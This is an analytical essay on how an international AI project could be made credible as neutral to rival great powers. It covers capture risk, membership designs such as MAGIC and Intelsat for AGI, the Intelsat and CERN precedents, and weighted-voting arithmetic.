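# Making an international AI project credible as neutral to rival great powers

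## What a rival power would need to believe about an international AI project

In an international AI project, several governments jointly sponsor and oversee the development of advanced AI. None exists at the frontier, where private companies in the United States and China build the strongest models. Most plans for one borrow from older ventures between states, above all from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, and Intelsat, the organisation through which a group of mostly Western governments began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The plans differ over who joins and who decides, but they share the difficulty that a rival, meaning a great power that competes with the project's strongest member, has to choose whether to join the project, tolerate it, race against it or attack it. The usual example is China facing an American-led project, though the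 United States would have the same choice if China led one.

The rival's main worry is that the project will one day serve a single state against it. The project is credibly neutral if the rival has good grounds to believe this will not happen, even when the stakes are highest. The threat to that belief is capture, in which one state gains effective control of the project through law, force, votes, staff or hidden technical means.

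### Why states might build AI together

A trained AI model is a file. Its contents, the model weights, are just a list of numbers, as the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Developers find those numbers by training the model. A program runs it on huge quantities of data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, repeating this for weeks or months. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and running both need compute, the chips and data centres that do the arithmetic. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of it, while one copy of the finished model runs on comparatively few chips. So whoever copies the weights and has enough compute can run the model without having paid to train it. Someone can carry the weights out of a building on a disk, but the data centre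 has to stay where it is, on some state's territory.

Brundage gives two practical reasons for states to share an AI project. The people who are good at securing AI and making it safe work for competing organisations, and a single project with a long lead could slow down when something looked dangerous. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research organisation, adds a political reason. If one country alone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the note defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can, that country may end up in control of everyone else. Partners could act as a check. Sharing would also spread the cost, since on the trends that Forethought cites, the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The note also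 lists drawbacks. Decisions could be slow and bureaucratic, more governments would have secrets to leak, and the project could concentrate more power in one place than well-regulated private companies would.

Five proposals come up repeatedly. A CERN for AI, in Brundage's version, would pool the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian effort. MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only body permitted to develop the most advanced AI. Intelsat for AGI, Forethought's plan, would give states votes in proportion to their investment, with a majority for the United States. An allied partnership would limit the work to the United States and its existing allies. A partnership of middle powers would exclude both the United States and China, much as European states built Airbus to compete with Boeing.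 Forethought mentions an "Airbus for AGI" mainly as a project that such countries could threaten to start to put pressure on the United States.

### Four things that "neutral" can mean

Supporters of any of these plans may call it neutral and mean quite different things by the word.

Impartial rules apply to every state in the same terms, but they can still give one state control of the project. For example, a charter might give each government one vote for every dollar it invests. The richest government would then hold a majority, take most of the profit, pick the managers and be able to use the model however it likes.

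Equal benefits mean that every state gets the same access or the same money. One government could build a model alone and offer it to all countries at one price, but the arrangement would last only until that government changed its mind. Something similar happened to a commercial model in June 2026, as *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts. The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the US government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access, and Anthropic withdrew the model from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept restricting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

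Independence from members means that the people who run the project take no instructions from any government. This alone would not reassure a rival. Even if the director and staff had perfect integrity, the charter they applied could reserve the best model for three founding members, and the member hosting the data centre could seize it by force.

Resistance to capture means that no state could take control even if it tried. Two hostile powers could achieve this by each holding one of two keys that are both needed to run the model. Neither could then use the model against the other. Every other country would have no vote and no share, and the staff would be the two powers' own officials.

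A rival has different reasons to care about fair rules, a fair share, resistance to capture and independent staff. Fair rules and a fair share determine what the project is worth to it while things go well. Resistance to capture determines whether that value survives when the strongest member has the most to gain by breaking the rules. Independent staff help with both until somebody uses force. Forethought's plan is an odd mixture by this measure. It gives the United States 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions, but also includes split model weights and shut-off switches whose stated purpose is to guard against American defection.

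### Why a promise is not enough

The strongest member may sincerely promise to share whatever the project produces, but by the time it has to keep that promise, it may hold power that nobody can check.

Today, the strongest member would lose trade, allies and perhaps a supply of chips if it broke the promise. If, to use made-up figures, that loss is 20 and the gain from cheating is 5, the member has reason to keep the promise. Now suppose the project produces a system that gives its controller decisive military and economic superiority. The gain from cheating might rise to 90, and the loss would fall towards zero because other states could no longer impose it. The strongest member would then have reason to break the promise, even though the treaty was unchanged. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gave the standard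 account of how it can lead a declining state to attack a rising one, even though some bargain would leave both better off. The rising state cannot bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger. Good faith does not solve this, partly because the government that makes a promise may not be the one that has to keep it.

Forethought's draft treaty would require a rival to rely on the project's later conduct in two ways. First, a country outside the project keeps its "good standing" by not training large models without the project's permission and by not attacking members. In exchange, it gets a share of the profits, access to whichever models the project chooses to open up, and a commitment that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. It gives up its own programme now, and the most valuable thing it receives is a promise about how others will behave later. Second, the treaty is only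 interim. Definitive arrangements would follow within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought has a decent reason for the delay, which is to avoid locking in major decisions too early. A rival would probably read the clause less kindly, because it postpones the final bargaining until the strongest member may have no need to bargain.

Openness gives a rival only limited assurance. Brundage would count his project as secure if weights could not leave the data centre "without a highly visible series of decisions with many people involved". That would be a strong safeguard against a thief or a rogue director, but it matters against a state that has already pulled far ahead only if somebody who sees the theft can still respond. A rival will therefore look for arrangements that keep cheating difficult after power has shifted, or that make the shift gradual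 enough for it to respond.

The problem runs in both directions. A Chinese-led project would ask Washington to accept the same kind of promise from Beijing.

### A simple test of acceptance

The rival's decision can take the form of an inequality. It accepts the project if

(1 − q)B − qL ≥ A

where q is the rival's own estimate of the chance of capture, B is what a project that stays shared is worth to it, L is what it loses if another state captures the project, and A is the value of its best alternative, which may be racing or sabotage. Zero stands for the rival's present position. The left-hand side is what the rival can expect from accepting: B with probability 1 − q, and a loss of L with probability q. Rearranging gives the highest chance of capture that it will put up with:

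q* = (B − A) / (B + L)

Take B = 10, L = 90 and A = −5, so that a race would leave the rival somewhat worse off than it is today. Then q* = 15/100, or 0.15. At exactly that level accepting is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5, the same as racing. If the rival puts the chance of capture at 0.20, accepting is worth −10 and it races. The numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured any of them. What they show is how the tolerable risk moves when the loss grows and the other values stay put:

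| Loss if captured (L) | Highest tolerable chance of capture (q*) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 |
| 90 | 0.15 |
| 190 | 0.075 |
| 490 | 0.03 |
| 1,490 | 0.01 |

A state that regards capture as the end of its independence belongs near the bottom of the table. It would have to be 97% or 99% sure that the project would not be captured, and it is hard to see what evidence about a hidden backdoor or a future president's intentions could justify that much confidence.

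But the table holds A fixed, which is questionable if the other side might win the race and then dominate everyone, because racing then exposes the rival to the same loss L. Let r be the chance that the rival races and ends up dominated, and suppose that otherwise it does as well as it would in a shared project. Then A = (1 − r)B − rL, which gives the −5 in the worked example when r = 0.15. Substituting this into the formula gives q* = r, so the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the loss. The rival accepts whenever it thinks the project is no more likely to be captured than the rival is to be dominated after a race. On this view, a power that expects to lose the race should accept a project with a fairly high risk of capture, while one that thinks the race is even will want a lower risk.

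A good deal depends on how the rival rates its own chances, and views in Washington and Beijing differ. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China's chip makers were "probably many years behind", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Writing from Beijing, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, described the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had come to the American frontier. An American negotiator who thinks China is many years behind is likely to greatly underestimate how hard it will be to satisfy a Chinese leadership that thinks it has nearly caught up.

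The ability to sabotage the project can also raise A. Forethought lists cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and even war among the threats that some countries could make against a solo American project, and a rival could make the same threats against a joint one. If it could set the project back easily and reliably, its best alternative might be worth 5 instead of −5, and q* in the worked example would fall from 0.15 to 0.05. A rival that merely tolerates the project from outside has less to gain than a member. With B at 4, A back at −5 and the other values unchanged, its q* is a little under 0.10.

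The q in the formula depends on what the rival believes, not the sponsors. Brundage suggests that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, might regularly test the project's defences, though he admits that there is a fine line between useful government involvement and capture by the national security state. An American engineer would see such tests as a way to lower the risk of theft, while a Chinese engineer would see them as giving an American spy agency regular practice at breaking in. Suspicion between the two countries already has practical effects. Xiao reports that the Chinese company Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in it.

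The strongest member will join only if the project serves it better than going it alone, and this may be the hardest requirement to meet. Forethought therefore presents its plan to Washington as a way to entrench American dominance, and reassures it that "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens". That reassurance might win votes in Congress, but it would give Beijing a reason to doubt the project's neutrality. Whether any design can satisfy both sides at once is an open question. One that does may later fail, because the rival can reassess it whenever the technology or the government in charge changes.

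### Where American and Chinese diplomacy stands

The official talks between Washington and Beijing give some idea of the starting point, but nothing in them comes close to a joint project. Forethought's reply to this objection is that an event could suddenly change political opinion, and that leaders in a hurry will use whatever plans exist.

An official US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, this was because the American side brought technical experts while the Chinese side brought political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion veered into trade and politics. Official talks on AI then stopped for two years, until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. In September the two countries' teams exchanged views on AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues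 on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments formally set up what the White House calls a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In their statements, both governments promised another exchange by the end of November (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstanding and to trade best practices for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

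Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that his government would resist regulation that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He also told reporters that he and Xi saw a need for "joint guardrails", though Thorbecke (2026) noted the lack of detail in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said in an interview that the two men had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, Reuters reported, he said that American laboratories must keep their lead and that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip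 China could buy under licence.

Specialists on both sides advise modest aims. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now and that trust is unrealistic and unnecessary. He recommends that each country improve its own safety work and tell the other some of what it is doing. MacCarthy and Schonander want the countries to exchange technical practices without bargaining. Xiao, who notes the growing competition between Chinese and American AI governance institutions, would begin with designated emergency contacts.

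Talks of this kind may do little to help meet the acceptance test. Sheehan explicitly hopes to build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, not in its intentions. Capture depends on intentions and opportunity, so even a successful dialogue could leave q roughly unchanged. It could also make the rival harder to persuade into a shared project, because if each government learns that the other is testing its models seriously, racing looks less dangerous and A rises.

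## Who is a member, and what a rival is offered

A project's membership list is public long before anyone builds a data centre, so it gives a rival early evidence about the project. The main proposals treat China, the usual rival, in four ways. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggests that the United States and China might champion the project together. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members, who would invite China to join later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States and its allies that would exclude China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership that would leave out both great powers and consist of "bridge powers", countries with AI talent, data and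 compute but not the scale to stay at the frontier alone.

| Plan | Founding members | What China is offered |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Possibly the US and China, with a first group of supporters | A founder's place and a share of the benefits, with no guarantee of access to the most advanced research |
| Intelsat for AGI | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | Later membership through buying equity |
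| Allied partnership | US and allies, probably including Taiwan | No membership, but some information and perhaps inspections |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized economies, with no fixed list | Nothing specific |

### The rival as a founder

China would have the strongest position under MAGIC, because a founder helps to write the charter and can refuse to sign until the safeguards satisfy it. But signing would also mean closing every frontier programme in China, because the signatories would protect MAGIC's monopoly by forbidding any other training run above a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25, twenty times that limit.

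Beijing would probably worry about how the treaty originated. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development would first impose moratoria at home, which would then lead to a treaty. Members would also restrict chip exports to countries that had not signed. In that case, China would be a founder in name only, signing a text that its competitors had drafted while they limited its supply of chips. Access is also a problem, because the plan combines broad participation in the moratorium with narrow participation in the most advanced research, and researchers would have to pass security checks. China might close its own programme and then find its scientists excluded from the only one left.

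Washington is probably the bigger obstacle to including China. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would refuse to have it there. Belfield thinks including an adversary would create an unacceptable risk of espionage and theft. Hausenloy and colleagues do not try to show how the politics could work.

### The rival invited later

Five of Forethought's nine founders already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because advanced chips depend on them. Taiwan, home of the chip maker TSMC, matters at least as much to the chip supply, but Forethought leaves it out to make Chinese membership more likely, which is a real concession to Beijing. Taiwan could apply later as "Chinese Taipei".

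China could join by buying equity and accepting the project's rules. It would then receive profits in proportion to its investment, some influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips, which is very valuable to a country under American export controls. However, only the founders would hold the pieces of the encrypted model weights and have access to the shut-off switches. They could also reject China's application, because excluding a willing applicant takes two-thirds of the votes and the founders together have 67%.

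A rival would lose a lot by refusing the invitation. To stay in good standing, a country could not exceed 10^27 operations in a training run without permission, and members would end all AI-related trade with any country that did. Forethought lists, among the attractions for Washington, commitments from other countries not to supply states outside good standing, and gives China and Russia as possible examples of such states. In the acceptance test, this pressure lowers A, the value of the rival's best alternative, and so raises the risk of capture it would tolerate, but it doesn't reduce the risk itself. If China joined under this pressure, it would still expect the worst of the project and might leave as soon as it could make good enough chips at home.

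### The case for American predominance

Forethought argues for giving the United States a majority because, without a joint project, the country is likely to dominate anyway. It is ahead in AI and has the largest economy, and could dominate through private companies or a national programme. It won't join a project that requires it to give up that position. Everyone else is therefore better off with a project that the United States leads, but in which the biggest decisions need other governments' consent, than with no joint project.

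Forethought also expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than any single democracy. Each member would fear domination by the others and demand checks, and few leaders of democracies want to rule as dictators. Forethought prefers a coalition to a project led by the United Nations, which it thinks would be less feasible, more exposed to stalemate in the Security Council and more likely to involve concessions to authoritarian governments. But it acknowledges that China would be less likely to join a coalition of democracies, and that racing or conflict could follow.

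I think the argument works for Canada, which has no prospect of building frontier AI alone, so its alternative to an American majority is complete American control. China's alternative is a programme of its own. The checks on the American majority would come from the eight other founders, and China would see that group as the American alliance system, since four belong to NATO and four are American partners in the Pacific. These governments might well restrain a president who wanted to dominate them, but it is much less clear that they would restrain one who wanted to use the project against China.

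The conflict between winning over Washington and reassuring Beijing begins with the choice of members. An American majority, founders who already share intelligence, and a secure supply of chips all help win over Washington but make Beijing harder to reassure. Leaving out Taiwan helps reassure Beijing but might lose the project votes in Congress.

### A club of allies

Belfield does not claim that the proposed partnership would be neutral. The American government would make the decisions after notifying and consulting its allies and the companies involved, which could object or withdraw. The data centres would be in the United States, guarded by its national security agencies. Chip makers would sell their best products to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. This would extend the current export controls on China.

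Belfield argues that such a project would alarm a rival less than a purely American one. A president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to sign on. The partners would need to tell one another when a training run was due, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, and they could share some of this with the rival, along with redacted safety tests. Investment would also rise in steps, so that as the project grew, a partner would find it harder to hide a separate project of similar size.

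These are reasonable points about secrecy, and a rival with good intelligence services would benefit from them. They are weaker against an advantage the United States holds openly. An ally that quits after training leaves the weights behind in an American data centre. Belfield himself writes that an adversary with no hope of winning the race can only accept American hegemony, reach an agreement or threaten escalating coercion. If the club will never admit that adversary, its only peaceful way to avoid hegemony is an agreement between blocs.

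### Middle powers on their own

Neither Washington nor Beijing would have a vote in a bridge-power partnership, which would remove the most obvious reason to suspect bias. But the project would run on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. They say that ending this dependence would take a parallel investment in semiconductors. Many of the likely members also rely on the United States for defence, and Belfield doubts that East Asian allies could hold out if Washington threatened to withdraw its protection. Beijing could therefore reasonably fear that the United States would take control of the project without being a member.

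Washington would have suspicions of its own, since one threat that Forethought imagines such countries making is to sell model weights to China.

Both powers might tolerate the partnership anyway, because it would start small. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, while China had 231,000 and the United States 1,079,000. Seizing a project of that size would add little to what either power already has. If the partnership caught up with the frontier, as its supporters hope, the loss from its capture and the temptation to seize it would both grow. The partnership also wouldn't stop the two great powers from racing each other. Its purpose is to protect its members' sovereignty, and the blueprint lists stronger armed forces among the benefits.

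### Intelsat and the Soviet Union

The United States chose Intelsat's founding members deliberately. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, and within a month the government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the talks, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). It feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to delay the talks. It also expected developing countries to favour one vote per country, while it wanted weighted votes that would preserve its dominance. Most of the resistance was likely to come from European governments protecting their colonial cable and radio networks, and the United States preferred to deal with them directly. It insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. The founders signed interim agreements in 1964.

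Those agreements promised permanent arrangements open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, including the Soviet Union. Negotiators settled the permanent text in 1971, but the Soviet Union did not take up the invitation and launched its own system, Intersputnik, that same year. This is about the closest historical test of inviting a rival late. The Soviet government also had other reasons to stay out, since most of its long-distance traffic was domestic.

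Forethought counts Intelsat as a success. Its Soviet-led rival, Intersputnik, stayed tiny, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. But the Soviet Union was well behind in the technology, and exclusion from a telephone and television network did not threaten its survival. China is much closer to the AI frontier, so a separate Chinese-led AI project could be a serious competitor. Forethought accepts that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. It suggests a compromise in which a small group of founders has full access to the technology and a wider membership has less.

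### CERN and Russia

A rival that is admitted has to consider whether it could later be expelled. Russia was never a member state of CERN, but it was an observer, and its institutes had worked with the laboratory under formal agreements since 1967. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes how this cooperation ended. On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council, made up of member governments' representatives, suspended Russia's observer status. It also stopped exchanges of money, materials and staff, as World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* reports. In June, CERN announced that the Council intended to end the cooperation agreements, in a statement that also cited the founders' wish to "bring nations and people together for the peaceful pursuit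 of science". The Council made the final decision in December 2023, and the agreements were to end on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia (CERN 2023).

About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked at CERN before the invasion. Around 90 found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, which has 16 member countries and is based in Dubna, near Moscow, but the two can start no new joint projects. Physics Today found CERN's researchers divided, and some critics argued that the break betrayed the laboratory's role as a bridge between countries.

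The Council had an unusually strong reason to act, and many people would have thought less of CERN had it done nothing. A rival would still notice that a scientific body followed its members' politics when a war divided them from a partner. For Beijing, the obvious comparison is a war over Taiwan. Most of the founding members Forethought proposes would probably oppose China in such a war, and China could lose its place in the project just when it most needed to know what the project was doing.

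The terms of Russia's participation in CERN made Russia easier to remove. CERN's cooperation agreements normally run for five years, and either side can prevent renewal by giving six months' notice. Russia's contributions were also replaceable. They consisted of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments and 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades. A cautious rival would therefore ask for full membership that the other members cannot cancel, or for control of something the project cannot easily replace.

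### The Shanghai organisation

The United States faces a version of the same choice over the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there. Its stated aims are cooperation and governance, and do not include building a shared model.

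Asia supplied 12 of the World AI Cooperation Organization's founders and Africa supplied 10, while the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative (both reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). By mid-August the organisation had 38 members and a secretariat (*China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026).

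Washington treats WAICO as a rival camp. The United States launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Five of its seven founders are also on Forethought's list. In August 2026, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported plans to exclude countries that also signed up with China. The State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of a related American statement on AI that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft named neither China nor WAICO, and it was still unsent in mid-August. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) judged in September that neither Pax Silica nor WAICO was yet a settled bloc.

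Kazakhstan has joined both the American and Chinese AI initiatives. It needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* describes it as the only country to have joined both. Pressure to choose a side makes countries in this position rarer, but they would be useful members of a joint project because each great power would have some reason to believe them if they vouched for the project.

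The word "independent" in WAICO's founding agreement seems to have done little to reassure Washington, which sees a Chinese sponsor and a Shanghai headquarters. Beijing has no obvious reason to put more trust in a project with an American majority and half its compute in the United States.

### Inspection instead of a joint project

Perhaps the two powers should each keep their own AI programme and let the other inspect it, rather than build AI together. Washington and Moscow did something similar under the START treaties, monitoring each other's nuclear weapons intensively without sharing an arsenal. Belfield raises the possibility of a "START for AI", and also proposes an international agency to monitor how countries regulate their developers.

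Some features of AI would help inspectors. Frontier training needs very large data centres, and many steps in making the chips have only one to three capable companies worldwide. By contrast, Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each nuclear-related good under international export control. Governments could register advanced chips, audit data centres and send cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would answer late. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about what it was computing.

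The acceptance test suggests why a rival might need less trust to accept inspection than to join a joint project. With the earlier figures (B = 10, L = 90, A = −5), it would tolerate up to a 0.15 chance of capture in a joint project. Under inspection it would gain less from cooperation, so suppose B falls to 6. But if the other side cheated, the rival would still have its own models, chips and engineers, so suppose L falls to 40. It would then tolerate up to an 11/46 chance of cheating, or about 0.24. The figures are invented, and the result depends on the smaller loss. If a few months of secret progress were enough for lasting dominance, L would stay at 90 and the threshold would drop to about 0.11, below the joint project's 0.15.

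Hausenloy and colleagues make a related objection to auditing systems after developers have built them. A model might improve rapidly during training, so they want people who can abort the run to oversee it constantly in one facility. They also admit that better algorithms will let developers do more with less compute, which would make the size of a training run a less reliable sign of danger. That would weaken both inspection and their own moratorium.

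Both MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI depend on inspection. MAGIC's signatories would have to verify that nobody was training advanced models elsewhere, and good standing in Forethought's Intelsat for AGI requires similar proof. A joint project therefore needs much of the same inspection system as inspected national programmes, plus confidence in a shared institution, which is a good reason to try inspection first. However, a joint project would make the inspectors' job easier. If only one site may train frontier models, any large training run elsewhere is a violation. With two national programmes, inspectors would have to judge whether each large run stayed within agreed limits, which would require looking closely at work that both governments badly want to hide.

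## Voting rules and who can block a decision

A rival that joins a project can't tell how much influence its share of the votes gives it until it knows how many votes each kind of decision needs. A state with 23% of the votes might be able to block anything it disliked under one rule, but never affect a result under another.

### Votes and voting power

The simplest rule gives every state one vote, as in the UN General Assembly and the CERN Council. Small states like this rule, but it lets a sponsor win control by recruiting friendly states, as China might in a body like WAICO. Governments that pay most of the costs usually insist on weighted voting, which ties votes to financial contributions or usage.

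A voting rule can require a supermajority, a threshold higher than a simple majority, such as two-thirds of the votes or, for some decisions at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), 85%. A veto lets one member block a decision alone. A charter can grant vetoes to named members, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. A member also has a veto in effect if it holds so many votes that the others can't reach the supermajority without it. Under a double majority, a proposal has to pass two separate counts. Most laws in the Council of the European Union, for instance, need the support of at least 55% of the governments, representing at least 65% of the population.

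Voting power is a member's ability to change the outcome, and it can differ greatly from the member's share of the votes. If three states hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and a proposal needs 51, it passes only when the first state and at least one of the others vote for it. The state with 49 votes therefore has as much power as the state with one. The Banzhaf index measures this power by counting, across every combination of yes votes that passes the proposal, how often each member's withdrawal would make it fail. A member's index is its count divided by the total for all members. In this example, the first state's count is three and the others' are one each, so their indices are 60%, 20% and 20%.

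A state can have votes but no power. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) describes the best-known case, Luxembourg in the European Community's Council from 1958 to 1972. The other five members had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes, Luxembourg had 1, and a decision needed 12. Any group of the other members had an even total, so it had either at least 12 votes or at most 10, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

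The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Governments don't vote that way, especially when they are allies, so the index is a guide to what the rules permit but doesn't predict well how anyone will vote.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

Intelsat's 1964 interim agreement gave the United States a majority but limited how it could use that majority. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, with a floor of 50.5%. The treaty's annex gives 61.0%, according to the text in the British foreign ministry's archive (FCDO, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The annex figure fits the floor better, because states that joined later could hold at most 17% between them. That would have reduced a 61.0% share to 50.6%, but a 60.1% share to just under half.

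Ordinary matters needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the American representative could decide them alone, provided that members with another 8.5% attended to make a quorum. Fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and the financial terms for new members, needed the American share plus a further 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so at least one European government had to agree. But if a dispute over the satellite type, a budget item, a contract or a launch lasted 60 days, the additional share required fell to 8.5%. Those three countries could then supply it by themselves, so a united Europe could delay these decisions for 60 days but couldn't stop them. None of the fourteen matters could pass without the United States.

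The European block could also fail once newcomers held their full 17%, because the United States could then get its extra 12.5% from them without any European support. Since new members can change the effect of a voting rule even when the rule stays the same, a rival has good reason to calculate its position at every stage of a project's growth, not only on the day it signs.

Intelsat's permanent agreement, in force from February 1973, capped any one member's votes at 40% and divided the excess equally among the other governors on the board. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. With 40% of the votes, the United States could stop a decision from passing the first way, but it needed three other governors to stop it from passing the second way. To pass a decision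 the first way, it needed at least three other governors who together held about 27% of the votes. *Space Law TOP*, a collection kept by Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces the voting article.

This protected against capture much better than the 1964 rule. It would still have disappointed a rival that wanted a veto, because the clause that prevented Washington from blocking a decision alone would have applied to Moscow too.

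Forethought notes that members took most decisions under the interim agreement unanimously, which suggests that they worked well together. The voting rules could still have shaped those decisions, because members knew what would happen if talks failed and the committee voted, and presumably bargained with that in mind.

### The arithmetic of Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan allocates votes according to equity. It gives the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders a combined 15%. It reserves 10% for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population, and offers the remaining 23% for sale.

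Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States holds by itself, so no other member's votes can change the outcome. China could spend about $230 billion to buy the whole 23%, assuming the trillion-dollar scale Forethought expects, and still have no more influence over an ordinary decision than a country that had bought nothing.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include choosing the company that builds the model, setting limits on the model's values, deploying the model, releasing its weights and excluding applicants. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, so if they all agree, everyone else combined falls just short of the third needed to block a decision.

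The outsiders' votes matter only when the founders disagree. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each has a little under 2%. If one of them defects, the remaining founders have about 65% and need another 1.5% from outsiders. The table gives the Banzhaf index, assuming that China buys everything on sale and the countries in good standing vote as one bloc.

| Voter | Share of votes | Power, ordinary matters | Power, major matters | Power, major matters without the founders' test |
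|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 100% | 21% | 52% |
| Each other founder | 1.9% | 0 | 8% | 1.6% |
| China | 23% | 0 | 7% | 21% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 0 | 7% | 15% |

On major matters, New Zealand would have slightly more power than China, with only a twelfth as many votes. This is because of the founders' test, under which four founders can block a proposal, while a proposal can easily pass without China. The index puts China's power at 7%, but even that is an overstatement, because it counts line-ups in which America's closest allies split at random, and China has no power when they vote together.

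The last column is included because the Forethought note's summary of the plan has the founders' test, but its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Dropping the test would triple China's index in this example. It would also remove the smaller founders' best protection against Washington, which could matter to China too because of how the plan treats companies.

Companies may buy equity but can't vote with it. If their shares simply drop out of the count, everybody else's percentage rises:

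| Equity held by companies | US share of votes | All founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| 22% | 66.7% | 85.9% | 14.1% |
| 23% | 67.5% | 87.0% | 13.0% |

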